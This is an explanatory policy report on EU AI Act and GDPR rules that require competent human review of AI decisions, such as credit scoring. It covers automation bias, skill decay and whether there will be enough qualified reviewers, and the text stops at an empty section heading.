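# Laws that require competent human review of AI, and whether there will be enough reviewers

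## What a human review rule takes for granted

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person monitors an AI system or checks its output, and has the power to correct or stop it. Many laws now require this. The European Union's AI Act requires it for systems that, for example, screen job applicants or score borrowers, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, described human review as the safeguard that US policymakers choose by default, from the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence to new state legislation.

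A "human review mandate" is any legal rule that makes the use of an AI system or its output depend on oversight or checking by a person. This report calls that person the reviewer, whatever title the law uses. All these mandates are based on the assumption that capable reviewers exist and will still exist after AI systems have taken over much of the work people used to learn from.

### One loan application

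Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score loan applications, and a self-employed electrician gets a low score. An employee must confirm or reject the refusal before it goes out. The score is wrong because the model treats uneven monthly income as a sign of default risk, and the electrician has signed contracts for the next three years.

To catch the mistake, the employee needs to understand lending well enough to see that the contracts make the income safe, and she needs to know that the system wasn't given the contracts. She has to see the contracts herself, not only the score, and have time to read them. She also needs the authority to overrule the system without having to answer for every override. If any one of these is missing, her review adds little. Even an experienced lender will miss the error if she has no time to read the contracts.

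HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, studied how people and automated processes share credit decisions and called human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases, such as the electrician's. But bank staff may not supply that judgement. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow a generic system that discriminated as one built to be fair. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the European Commission, added that the fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not remove it. Reviewers may miss discrimination because it shows up across hundreds of files and they see one file at a time. If so, part of the failure came from what they could see rather than from how good they were at their jobs.

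The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, rather than a procedural formality. The EDPS found wrong assumptions behind oversight arrangements, including that operators know what to do, are able to do it, and will have the right intentions.

### Competence and how it differs from a title

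Competence here means the ability to detect the errors that matter in a given task. A licence or a course certificate may be evidence of competence, sometimes good evidence, but is not the same thing. A related measure is unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task, or finds its errors, without the AI system. *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 opinion piece on the World Economic Forum's website, proposes testing any oversight arrangement by whether the reviewer could still do the job without the AI. That seems a sensible minimum, but it isn't sufficient, because a person can do a task well alone and still be poor at noticing when a machine has done it badly.

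The main reason for the gap is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss problems it fails to flag (an error of omission). The same World Economic Forum piece cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made both kinds of error, at rates of around 55%, even when information that would have exposed the fault was available.

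Whether human review improves accuracy depends on competence in this narrow sense. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article from a psychology magazine, gives the example of a diagnostic system that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. If we assume (the article does not) that each diagnosis is a simple yes or no and that the doctor's mistakes are independent of the system's, the two disagree in 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of cases, and the system is right in 18 of those 26. A doctor who overrules the system at every disagreement lowers accuracy to her own 80%. If she never overrules it, accuracy stays at 90% and her review adds nothing. Both are wrong together in only 2% of cases, so a doctor who always knew when to overrule the system would raise accuracy to 98%.

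The independence assumption is generous because hard cases tend to be hard for everyone, so the true ceiling is probably lower. The benefit of review depends entirely on telling a good disagreement from a bad one, and neither a diploma nor an average accuracy score measures that ability directly. Experiments so far suggest that people often lack it. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) review the evidence, including a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, and conclude that simply pairing a person with an AI system often gives worse results than the stronger of the two alone. They also warn that most of those experiments used simple classifiers that predate today's large language models, and that results varied enormously between experiments.

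### Why practice matters: Bainbridge's argument

Reviewers come out of a training pipeline, the education, junior work and supervised practice through which a profession produces experts. The classic account of what automation does to the people in such a pipeline is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants. It starts from the observation that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator is usually left with two jobs, checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it doesn't.

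Taking over requires skill that fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may have become a novice again. Bainbridge also pointed out that people retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and that they build working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Without practical exercises, learners don't retain what they are taught in a classroom, because they have no framework to fit it into.

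People therefore gain competence through practice with feedback and lose it through disuse, even if their job title stays the same. Bainbridge also saw that automation's effect on skill is delayed. The monitors of automated plants in her day were former manual operators, who relied on skills that later generations could not be expected to have. For this reason alone, a newly automated workplace can look well supervised for years. Operators tend to have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than average when they have less.

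Monitoring is no easier. Vigilance studies had already shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also wrote that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task" if the firm installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, since the operator then has no obvious standard by which to judge those decisions.

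She proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them a simulator. She acknowledged that simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of. She also suggested that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, because they give operators the fewest chances to practise. Her first remedy has since become law in some professions as a practice floor, a minimum amount of recent work that a person must have done to remain qualified.

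Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants may apply even more strongly to loan review. Margondai and colleagues cite research on airline pilots in which automation left manual flying skills largely intact but eroded mental ones, such as diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next. A loan officer's skills are all mental. The evidence on AI specifically is thinner. The best-known field study found that experienced doctors detected less in unassisted colonoscopies after their clinics had introduced AI, but that result is contested. Research on older tools found the opposite effect, with two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, concluding that calculators improved pupils' skills. However, pupils with calculators still had to work out what to calculate, while a system that drafts the whole credit assessment leaves the reviewer much less to do. Bainbridge's mechanism is plausible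 for AI review, but nobody has yet measured how fast the stock of skilled reviewers shrinks.

### Green's survey of oversight policies

If competence is this fragile, we would expect policymakers to ask for evidence that reviewers can do the job the rules give them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) looked for such evidence. He collected 41 policy documents that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them by what they require. Some restrict decisions that rest "solely" on automation, some require that officials keep discretion over the algorithm's advice, and some require that the human contribution be "meaningful".

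He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice, and when they override the algorithm, they often reject good advice. He also concluded that, because the oversight does not work, its main effect is to make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable. It also lets agencies and vendors shift the blame for harm onto the official doing the review.

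Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they respond to an algorithm's failings by adding a person, as though human strengths would cancel out machine weaknesses. Bainbridge had doubted such lists for much the same reason: they leave out how people and machines work together.

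Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm would first have to justify using it in the decision and show empirical evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved that justification through a democratic process. This would shift the burden of proof from the reviewer, who now has to catch the algorithm's errors, to the agency, which would have to show beforehand that a reviewer can catch them. The proposal covers only governments, so it would not apply to the electrician's bank.

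### What defenders of oversight reply

Green's own material includes a case in which human review worked, at least in part. Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used an algorithm that scored the risk to a child, and for a time the tool displayed some wrong scores. The staff caught many of them. They also heard what each caller reported, so they could check the score against it. People can sometimes do this work, then, and the useful question is what conditions allow them to.

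Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The loan officer's needs fit this list fairly well, with self-control covering the employee who knows better but is too tired to act on it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on this work. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe, and they distinguish three levels of ambition: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results together than the human or the system could alone. They would also divide the work among several people. A radiologist might correct individual reports, while developers watch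 for a slow decline in the system's accuracy and a compliance officer enforces the rules. This division would help with the problem in the lending experiment, because someone would be looking at the pattern of decisions as well as at individual files.

*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) assumes that overseers will sometimes lack competence or have bad incentives, and asks institutions to plan for this with measures such as fixed-term mandates and collective decisions. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a piece in The Parliament Magazine, proposes testing each high-risk use to see whether people can use good advice and correct bad advice.

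The best reply to Green is that failures of badly designed oversight don't show that well-designed oversight must fail, and that nobody has a better answer for the risks that remain after engineers have done what they can. This seems right as far as it goes, and the two camps then disagree less than their language suggests, since both want evidence that a particular arrangement works. But meeting each condition on the defenders' lists takes skilled people's time. Gaube and colleagues themselves leave open what should happen when effective oversight is impossible or infeasible.

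### Three legal forms of oversight

Part of the disagreement may come from treating oversight as one thing. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (2026; ADM stands for automated decision-making), Goldenfein argues that scholars have drawn general lessons from highly stylised experiments, while the law can require a human in three different roles: final decision-maker, system operator, or supply chain input. Each role gives the person a different relation to the organisation that controls the system and a different share of the blame.

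The bank employee is a final decision-maker, because the refusal becomes a decision when she confirms it. A system operator, such as a pilot or a control-room operator, supervises a continuous process and steps in when needed. "Supply chain input" seems to describe work such as content moderation, where an organisation buys many judgements and feeds them into a larger process. The distinction matters for competence because these jobs use different skills and give different amounts of practice. An operator may go months without an incident, while a moderator may handle hundreds of items a day.

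Goldenfein argues that mandates persist despite their poor record because a human overseer lets managers balance regulatory compliance, efficiency and liability. This makes the role useful to an organisation whether or not the person in it catches errors. His claim that studies "consistently" find no improvement in system performance is too strong, given the evidence from Allegheny County. But the point about incentives doesn't depend on that claim, since a firm that needs a signature for legal reasons has no strong motive to pay for a competent reviewer.

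### Three kinds of scarcity

"Not enough reviewers" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

There may be too few qualified people. A small-town bank may have nobody who understands farm lending, even with a generous staffing budget, and training someone takes years. In that case, the remedy is to train more people or to adopt a rule that lets people in other places or professions do the checking.

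Even if there are enough qualified reviewers, they may have too little time for each case. Green told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, according to his department, the University of Michigan's Ford School (2025). An employee with 200 files in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. More staff or a cap on caseloads would help her in a way that another course on AI would not.

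Even when there are enough qualified reviewers with enough time, their skills may have faded. This shortage is the hardest to detect because their licences are still valid and the files are still signed. Only testing reviewers without the system, or planting errors for them to catch, would reveal it. Practice floors, which require reviewers to work a minimum number of cases without the system, address the problem, but the employer gives up the system's savings on those cases.

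The remedies can also work against each other. If a bank lets the AI system settle routine applications, its loan officers have more time for the difficult ones, but junior staff lose the routine files from which they learned what an ordinary application looks like. In the extreme, the bank is left with jobs in which people only approve or correct machine output and never do the underlying work. Bainbridge considered this kind of monitoring job among the worst there are, because it is boring yet carries responsibility, and the worker has no chance to acquire the abilities that responsibility requires.

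### Four questions to put to each law

Laws that require human review differ in four ways. The first is who may review, which can be limited to members of a named profession or left to the organisation to decide. The second is what the reviewer must be able to do. Article 14 of the AI Act lists five abilities, while some other laws rely on a word like "meaningful". The third is how reviewers show and maintain their competence, which might be through a single examination, a yearly course or a count of recent cases. The fourth is what happens when no qualified reviewer is available. The law may forbid the use of the system, let the decision wait, or accept a less qualified person's signature. If the law makes no provision, the organisation that wanted to use the system decides.

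## The EU AI Act: competent overseers and AI literacy

The EU's AI Act attaches its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI that acts as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. One of the duties is human oversight, which the Act divides between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. If a bank licenses a scoring model from a software company, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

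Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the Commission's *Article 26* page.

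The emphasis on the provider comes from EU product safety law, which puts most duties on the manufacturer. It also fits how the Commission's advisers thought about oversight before there was a bill. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces the idea to an expert group that the Commission set up to write ethics guidelines. The group treated oversight as one safeguard among several and accepted that intensive testing could make up for weak supervision. Article 14(2) keeps some of this approach by directing oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. A defender of the Act can therefore fairly reply to its critics that nobody meant the overseer to be the only protection against a wrong refusal.

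### Five abilities

Article 14(4) lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The electrician's loan application from the previous section helps illustrate them.

The loan officer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions. In this case, she needs to know that the model counts uneven income against applicants, which she can learn only if the provider has discovered and documented it. She must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. A score of 540 might mean a predicted default rate or only the applicant's rank among others, and an officer who confuses the two will misjudge how certain the prediction is.

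Finally, the officer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, and to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt. A bank that stops its model has to go back to assessing applications by hand, which works only if its staff still know how.

All five abilities concern how a person deals with the system, and none is the ability to do the underlying job. The officer could have all five and still not know whether three months of signed contracts make an electrician a safe borrower. Neither Article 14(4) nor Article 26(2) explicitly requires knowledge of lending, though it is sensible to read that requirement into both. An anomaly in a credit system is a bad credit judgement, so "detecting anomalies" arguably implies knowledge of lending, and the "necessary competence" in Article 26(2) arguably includes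 it too. Article 14(4) also only requires the provider to enable oversight, so a provider can comply in full even if its customer appoints someone who cannot use anything it has supplied.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people, usually from a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. No other part of Article 14 specifies a number of reviewers.

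The word "separately" is important. Suppose each reviewer would approve one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve only one false match in 25. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and defers to it, the rate stays at one in five.

Recital 73 makes the rule easier to satisfy. (Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and guide its interpretation, but impose no duties.) The two people may come from different organisations, one of them may be the person operating the system, and recording both checks in the system's logs can be enough. Article 14(5) also exempts uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the two-person check disproportionate. Since police forces and border agencies are the most obvious users of these systems, the exception could remove much of the rule. It requires no evidence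 that one reviewer does as well as two, though Article 26(2) would still require the remaining reviewer to be competent.

### What the Act leaves open

Neither article gives the deployer a way to recognise competence. The Act specifies no profession, qualification or test for overseers, no minimum amount of practice, and no ratio of overseers to decisions. Overseers also have no explicit duty to stay competent after they are appointed. Article 26(3) instead preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

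Recital 91 comes closest to defining the necessary competence, which it describes as including, in particular, "an adequate level of AI literacy". AI literacy is knowledge about AI and doesn't include knowledge of the field in which the system is used, such as lending or teaching.

A decent argument for this openness is that high-risk systems range from exam grading to water supply, and no single qualification could suit all of them. But the Act could have required each deployer to write down what its own overseers need to be able to do and to test them on it.

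The provider could fill the gap, at least on paper, by stating the required qualifications in the instructions for use, which Article 26(1) obliges deployers to follow. An instruction such as "overseers need three years' experience in consumer lending" would be close to a legal requirement. But the provider has a commercial reason not to write one, since each such demand shrinks its market.

The missing detail could also come from a harmonised standard, a technical document that gives those who follow it a legal presumption that they comply. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff updated in October 2026, records that the two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 only one of the standards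 had been published, and it covers quality management in organisations that provide AI.

The standard on human oversight is still a draft. Its public comment period runs from 7 August to 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN. DIN says the draft is not specific to any sector and is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A bank that builds its own model is one of these, but a bank that licenses a model is outside the main audience. A general standard is also unlikely to settle how much lending experience an overseer needs. The first edition may be rushed, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional procedure that lets them skip the formal vote if the public enquiry is favourable. They would then deal with the comments in the next version.

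### AI literacy before and after July 2026

Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 to every provider and deployer of an AI system, whether or not the system is high-risk. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause.

The original Article 4 required organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this wording on 27 July 2026. Under the new text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, organisations must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy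 of any individual". They must still consider what their staff already know and whom the system will affect. The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and the board of national representatives that advises on the Act must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

The softer Article 4 is a compromise between keeping the old duty and dropping it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the duty on organisations and leaving the Commission and the member states to encourage literacy, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Parliament rejected this in March 2026 and proposed keeping the duty in a weaker form that used the word "support". The Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional agreement with Parliament in May, and the final text uses Parliament's wording almost unchanged.

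The case for the change is mainly about small firms. The old duty applied to a three-person accountancy practice that used a chatbot to draft letters, and nobody had defined its terms. Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, a brief from the European think tank Interface, note that smaller firms saw a uniform standard as disproportionate. They also cite Eurostat figures showing that 20% of EU enterprises with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, so the number of firms facing an undefined duty was rising quickly. Another argument for the change is that employers can offer training but can't guarantee that staff will retain it.

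One argument against the change is that an employer might now meet its duty by circulating a training video that employees forget. If an employee then turns out not to understand the system, the employer can cite the new sentence in its defense. Velasco and colleagues accept that the amendment reduces firms' legal exposure but object that it doesn't resolve the underlying vagueness. Legislators could have exempted small firms, or kept the stronger duty for people who oversee consequential systems, instead of weakening it for everyone.

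The old wording was not very strong either. "To their best extent" already required only effort, and a regulator would have struggled to show that any given level of AI literacy was insufficient. The amendment left the separate duties for high-risk systems in place. The bigger problem is that those duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. For more than sixteen months after the change, Article 4 is therefore the Act's only rule in force on what a loan officer who reviews a credit model must know.

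### Whether the training works

In an Interface brief published on 25 August 2026, Velasco and colleagues report finding no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 requires. They suggest three reasons. First, companies train people to use AI productively, whereas the law is about whether they understand how it fails. Second, nobody accredits the courses, and the Commission doesn't accept completion of a course as proof of compliance, so sellers have little reason to check what people learned. Third, the existing validated tests of AI literacy were made for students and the general public.

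A law that relies on training to produce competent overseers depends on a method that nobody has yet shown to work. Some programmes may still work well without anyone having measured them.

The brief proposes three cumulative tiers. Everyone in an organisation would get a baseline. People whose jobs require them to use AI would learn the limits of their particular systems and how to verify the output. People who operate or oversee high-risk systems would also need to recognise malfunction and drift (a gradual decline in performance as the world changes), detect bias, and know when to override the system. Their employer would keep a documented assessment of their competence and of their assignment to the role, and review it at least once a year or whenever the system changes.

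An annual review would improve on Article 26, which doesn't require overseers to maintain their competence. However, the brief recommends that employers assess competence while acknowledging that there is not yet a validated way to measure whether training improves understanding. For the same reason, it advises against certificates for now, unlike the UK, where people who complete government-benchmarked courses earn a digital badge. Another problem is that the top tier, like Article 14, covers knowledge of the system, so a reviewer could pass every year while losing her ability to assess a loan without the model, the kind of loss Bainbridge warned about.

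### Making people aware of a bias

Article 14 names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They find almost nothing in the legislative history to explain why it is the only bias named. The European Parliament had warned in an earlier opinion that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, and that they then miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills. Recital 73 contains neither warning, so the Act names the bias without mentioning its connection with practice.

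The Act also makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to stay aware of automation bias, even though the deployer controls many of its known causes, such as workload, tiredness, training and how far people have to answer for their decisions. The provider controls the interface and the instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a notice requirement. A bank's loan officers might then see a warning on the screen but still have to review 200 files a day. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer's duty to appoint competent people should also include a duty to address the causes it controls. They call this reading plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

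Enforcement is even harder. A regulator could rarely prove automation bias from one decision, because a reviewer who agrees with a wrong output may have reached the wrong answer on her own. The regulator would need many decisions, or an expensive re-enactment under experimental conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the only workable option for now. An expert could examine what the overseers had been told and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention.

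Even then, someone has to know what the right answer was. They borrow an example from hiring. A provider declares its system fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate is 30% and the men's 40%, a ratio of 75%, so the shortlist fails the provider's own test. But one more woman on the list would have made the ratio 100%, and an overseer might reasonably see nothing wrong. A court would apply a different test, since EU discrimination law relies less on statistics and more on context. If the overseer accepts the list, it isn't clear that she has made an error, let alone that the system caused it.

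Constant warnings about trusting machines too much may also lead people to reject good advice, which Green found they already do. A provider worried about liability might even design its system to encourage doubt. Wrong overrides would then harm the deployer and the people it makes decisions about.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, cover all the relevant biases, and bind deployers as well as providers. They think it would be ideal to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect lawmakers to find this too expensive, so they suggest a checklist as a fallback. They seem right to prefer testing. They also thought the Act was unlikely to be amended soon, but an amendment came within a year or so and left the sentence on automation bias unchanged.

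### Dates, fines and the edge of the high-risk category

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, the start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The Commission had wanted to tie the start to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, so the duties will begin even if the standard on human oversight is unfinished.

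Many systems will be exempt for longer. The duties cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas explains that if one unit was lawfully marketed before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A bank could therefore buy a credit model in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26 if the same model was on sale in November 2027 and its design hasn't changed. Lenders update their scoring models often, so the exemption will depend heavily on which updates count as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline of August 2030.

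Under Article 99(4) of the Act, providers and deployers that breach their high-risk duties face the same maximum fine as those that breach the transparency rules. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* reports that this maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms and, since the Omnibus, somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. The 2024 text sets no fine for breaching Article 4, so penalties for neglecting AI literacy depend on national law.

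Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, an organisation cannot avoid these obligations simply by having a person sign off each decision. A system is high-risk because of its intended purpose, which human involvement doesn't change. The draft treats human oversight as a consequence of high-risk status, and a provider cannot label a system low-risk just by requiring that a person be involved.

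Article 6(3) provides a narrower exemption for systems that only perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or that improve work a person has already finished, as long as they don't profile individuals. One of the draft's examples is a system that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. It qualifies partly because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before she decides. But Articles 14 and 26 don't apply to exempt systems, so the softened Article 4 is the Act's only remaining rule on her competence, even though the exemption depends on her review. If she reads only the summary, the system shapes her decision in a way that an exempt system is not supposed to do.

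Laux and Ruschemeier identified this gap before the guidelines appeared. They suggest requiring providers to check their systems against the safeguards on automation bias before claiming the exemption. The guidelines could still change, and they will not be binding even in final form. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting them. The European Commission plans separate guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers, which would be the natural place to explain what "necessary competence" means.

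### A lender that cannot find a reviewer

Suppose a lender with 400 employees licenses a credit model that first comes on the market in January 2028, so the full duties apply. It lends to households and self-employed people. The draft guidelines count the self-employed as natural persons, but would exclude a system that scores an unincorporated business on business data alone. The lender spends nine months advertising for someone who can challenge the model and hires nobody. Its loan officers know lending well, but none can follow the provider's documentation or judge when the model is likely to be wrong.

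On a strict reading, the lender must not use the model if nobody there has the necessary competence. Article 26(2) uses the word "shall" and has no exception for a tight labour market. The drafters did write exceptions elsewhere, such as the one to the two-person check. Each day of use without a competent overseer is therefore a breach, and the obvious way to end it is to switch the model off.

The weakness of this reading is that Article 26 explicitly prohibits or suspends use of a system in other cases, but not when a deployer lacks a competent overseer. A public authority must not use a system that is missing from the EU database. Any deployer must suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that following the instructions for use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

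The more permissive reading is that the lender may train and appoint its own people. Article 26(2) lists training and support alongside competence, which suggests that an employer can train staff to be competent as well as hire people who already are, and Article 26(3) leaves the organisation of the work to the deployer. Article 26(2) also refers to "persons" in the plural and does not require them to be employees. Two senior loan officers could therefore review individual files while an outside statistician, perhaps shared with other lenders, watches for patterns across them.

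The permissive reading is probably the better one in law, but it has a limit. The word "necessary" sets a minimum standard, and Article 14 makes effective oversight the purpose of the rules. If the officers finish a two-day course and still cannot tell a good score from a bad one, they are not competent, and the lender would have to stop using the system or, better, not start, just as under the strict reading. The two readings therefore differ less about the rule than about who decides when training has succeeded, which in the first instance is the lender.

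There are few outside checks. Before the model goes on sale, the provider assesses its own compliance with Article 14, because the Act doesn't require an independent body to examine credit-scoring systems. Once the lender is using the model, the national financial supervisor would normally be the authority in charge. The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office new exclusive powers, but Cuatrecasas lists systems used by regulated financial institutions among the exclusions. Under Article 26(5), a financial institution that follows the governance rules of financial services law is also treated as meeting its duty to monitor the system. This doesn't apply to its duty to appoint competent overseers.

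In the 2024 text, Article 27 requires lenders to assess a credit model's effect on fundamental rights before first use, describe their oversight arrangements in the assessment, and notify the authority of the results. Lenders must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. The supervisor could learn from these documents who the overseers are, what courses they took and, if the logs record it, how long they spent on each file. It could infer little from a very low override rate, since both an excellent model and an inattentive reviewer would produce one.

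A better check would be to plant faulty files and count how many the officers catch, but it would take many files to measure each officer's detection rate precisely. If an officer catches 12 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for her true detection rate is about 36% to 81%, which is too wide to distinguish a poor reviewer from a good one. With 200 planted files and the same success rate, the interval would narrow to roughly 53% to 67%. The Act doesn't require the lender to run such a test, and it sets no minimum detection rate.

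The possible fine gives the lender some reason to comply. If it has a turnover of €120 million and qualifies as a small mid-cap, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €3.6 million. For a larger bank, the maximum would be at least €15 million. But before imposing any fine under Article 26(2), the supervisor would have to show that the officers lacked the necessary competence, and the Act provides no measure of competence.

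## GDPR Article 22 and its British and Californian counterparts

The AI Act's duties on lenders start in December 2027 at the earliest, but the electrician whose loan the bank refused already has some protection under Article 22 of the GDPR. Since May 2018, it has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example.

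If someone takes part in making the decision, it isn't "solely" automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. If nobody does, the organisation may still automate the decision when this is necessary for a contract with the person affected, when a law authorises it, or when that person explicitly consents. Article 22(3) requires an organisation that relies on a contract or consent to let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

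In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish between two roles a person can have in an automated process. A person acting as a gate must contribute before the process produces anything, while a person acting as a switch can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. A loan officer who must confirm each refusal is a gate, and an employee who looks at a refusal only after the applicant complains is closer to a switch. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine", so an employee can be necessary to every decision without contributing judgement to any of them.

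### Why a token review pays

If the bank lets its model decide alone, it must qualify for one of the three exceptions, tell applicants that the decision is automated, give them meaningful information about the logic, and keep someone available for those who object. These duties no longer apply if an employee clicks "confirm" on each refusal and the click counts as human involvement. A careful review would then cost far more than the click and bring no further benefit under Article 22. An outsider who sees only the signed refusal can't tell whether the employee reviewed the application carefully or just clicked.

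This problem is worse because applicants, who have the strongest interest in exposing a token review, have little reason to suspect one. An applicant who is told that a refusal was automated can ask for a person to review it. But if an employee has rubber-stamped the refusal, the applicant may never learn how much the machine contributed.

A breach of Article 22 can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply. Decisions outside Article 22 are still subject to data protection law. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, notes that many of them still carry review and transparency obligations under other rules. But those obligations are more general, and a bank that wants to avoid Article 22's specific ones still has an incentive to put a person's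 name on a refusal.

### The authorities' test

The EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines known as WP251 in 2017 and revised them in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies machine-generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Involvement counts only if the person has "the authority and competence to change the decision" and considers all the relevant data. The organisation should also record in its data protection impact assessment how much people are involved and at what stage.

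In legal English, "competence" can mean either power or skill. Skill is the more natural reading here because the guidelines mention authority separately. The wording for reviews under Article 22(3) supports this, since it calls for "appropriate authority and capability". The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has quoted that passage in its work on auditing AI. The guidelines don't explain how much skill is enough or how to prove it, and they don't bind the courts.

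A reviewer under Article 22(3) also has more information to consider. Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a law firm's summary of the 2017 draft, describes a thorough assessment that includes any additional information the person provides. This could matter a great deal to the electrician, because the officer who confirms the original refusal may never see the three months of signed contracts, but the electrician can submit them when contesting it. The later review may well be better, although the electrician has to ask for it and goes without the loan in the meantime.

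### When a score is the decision

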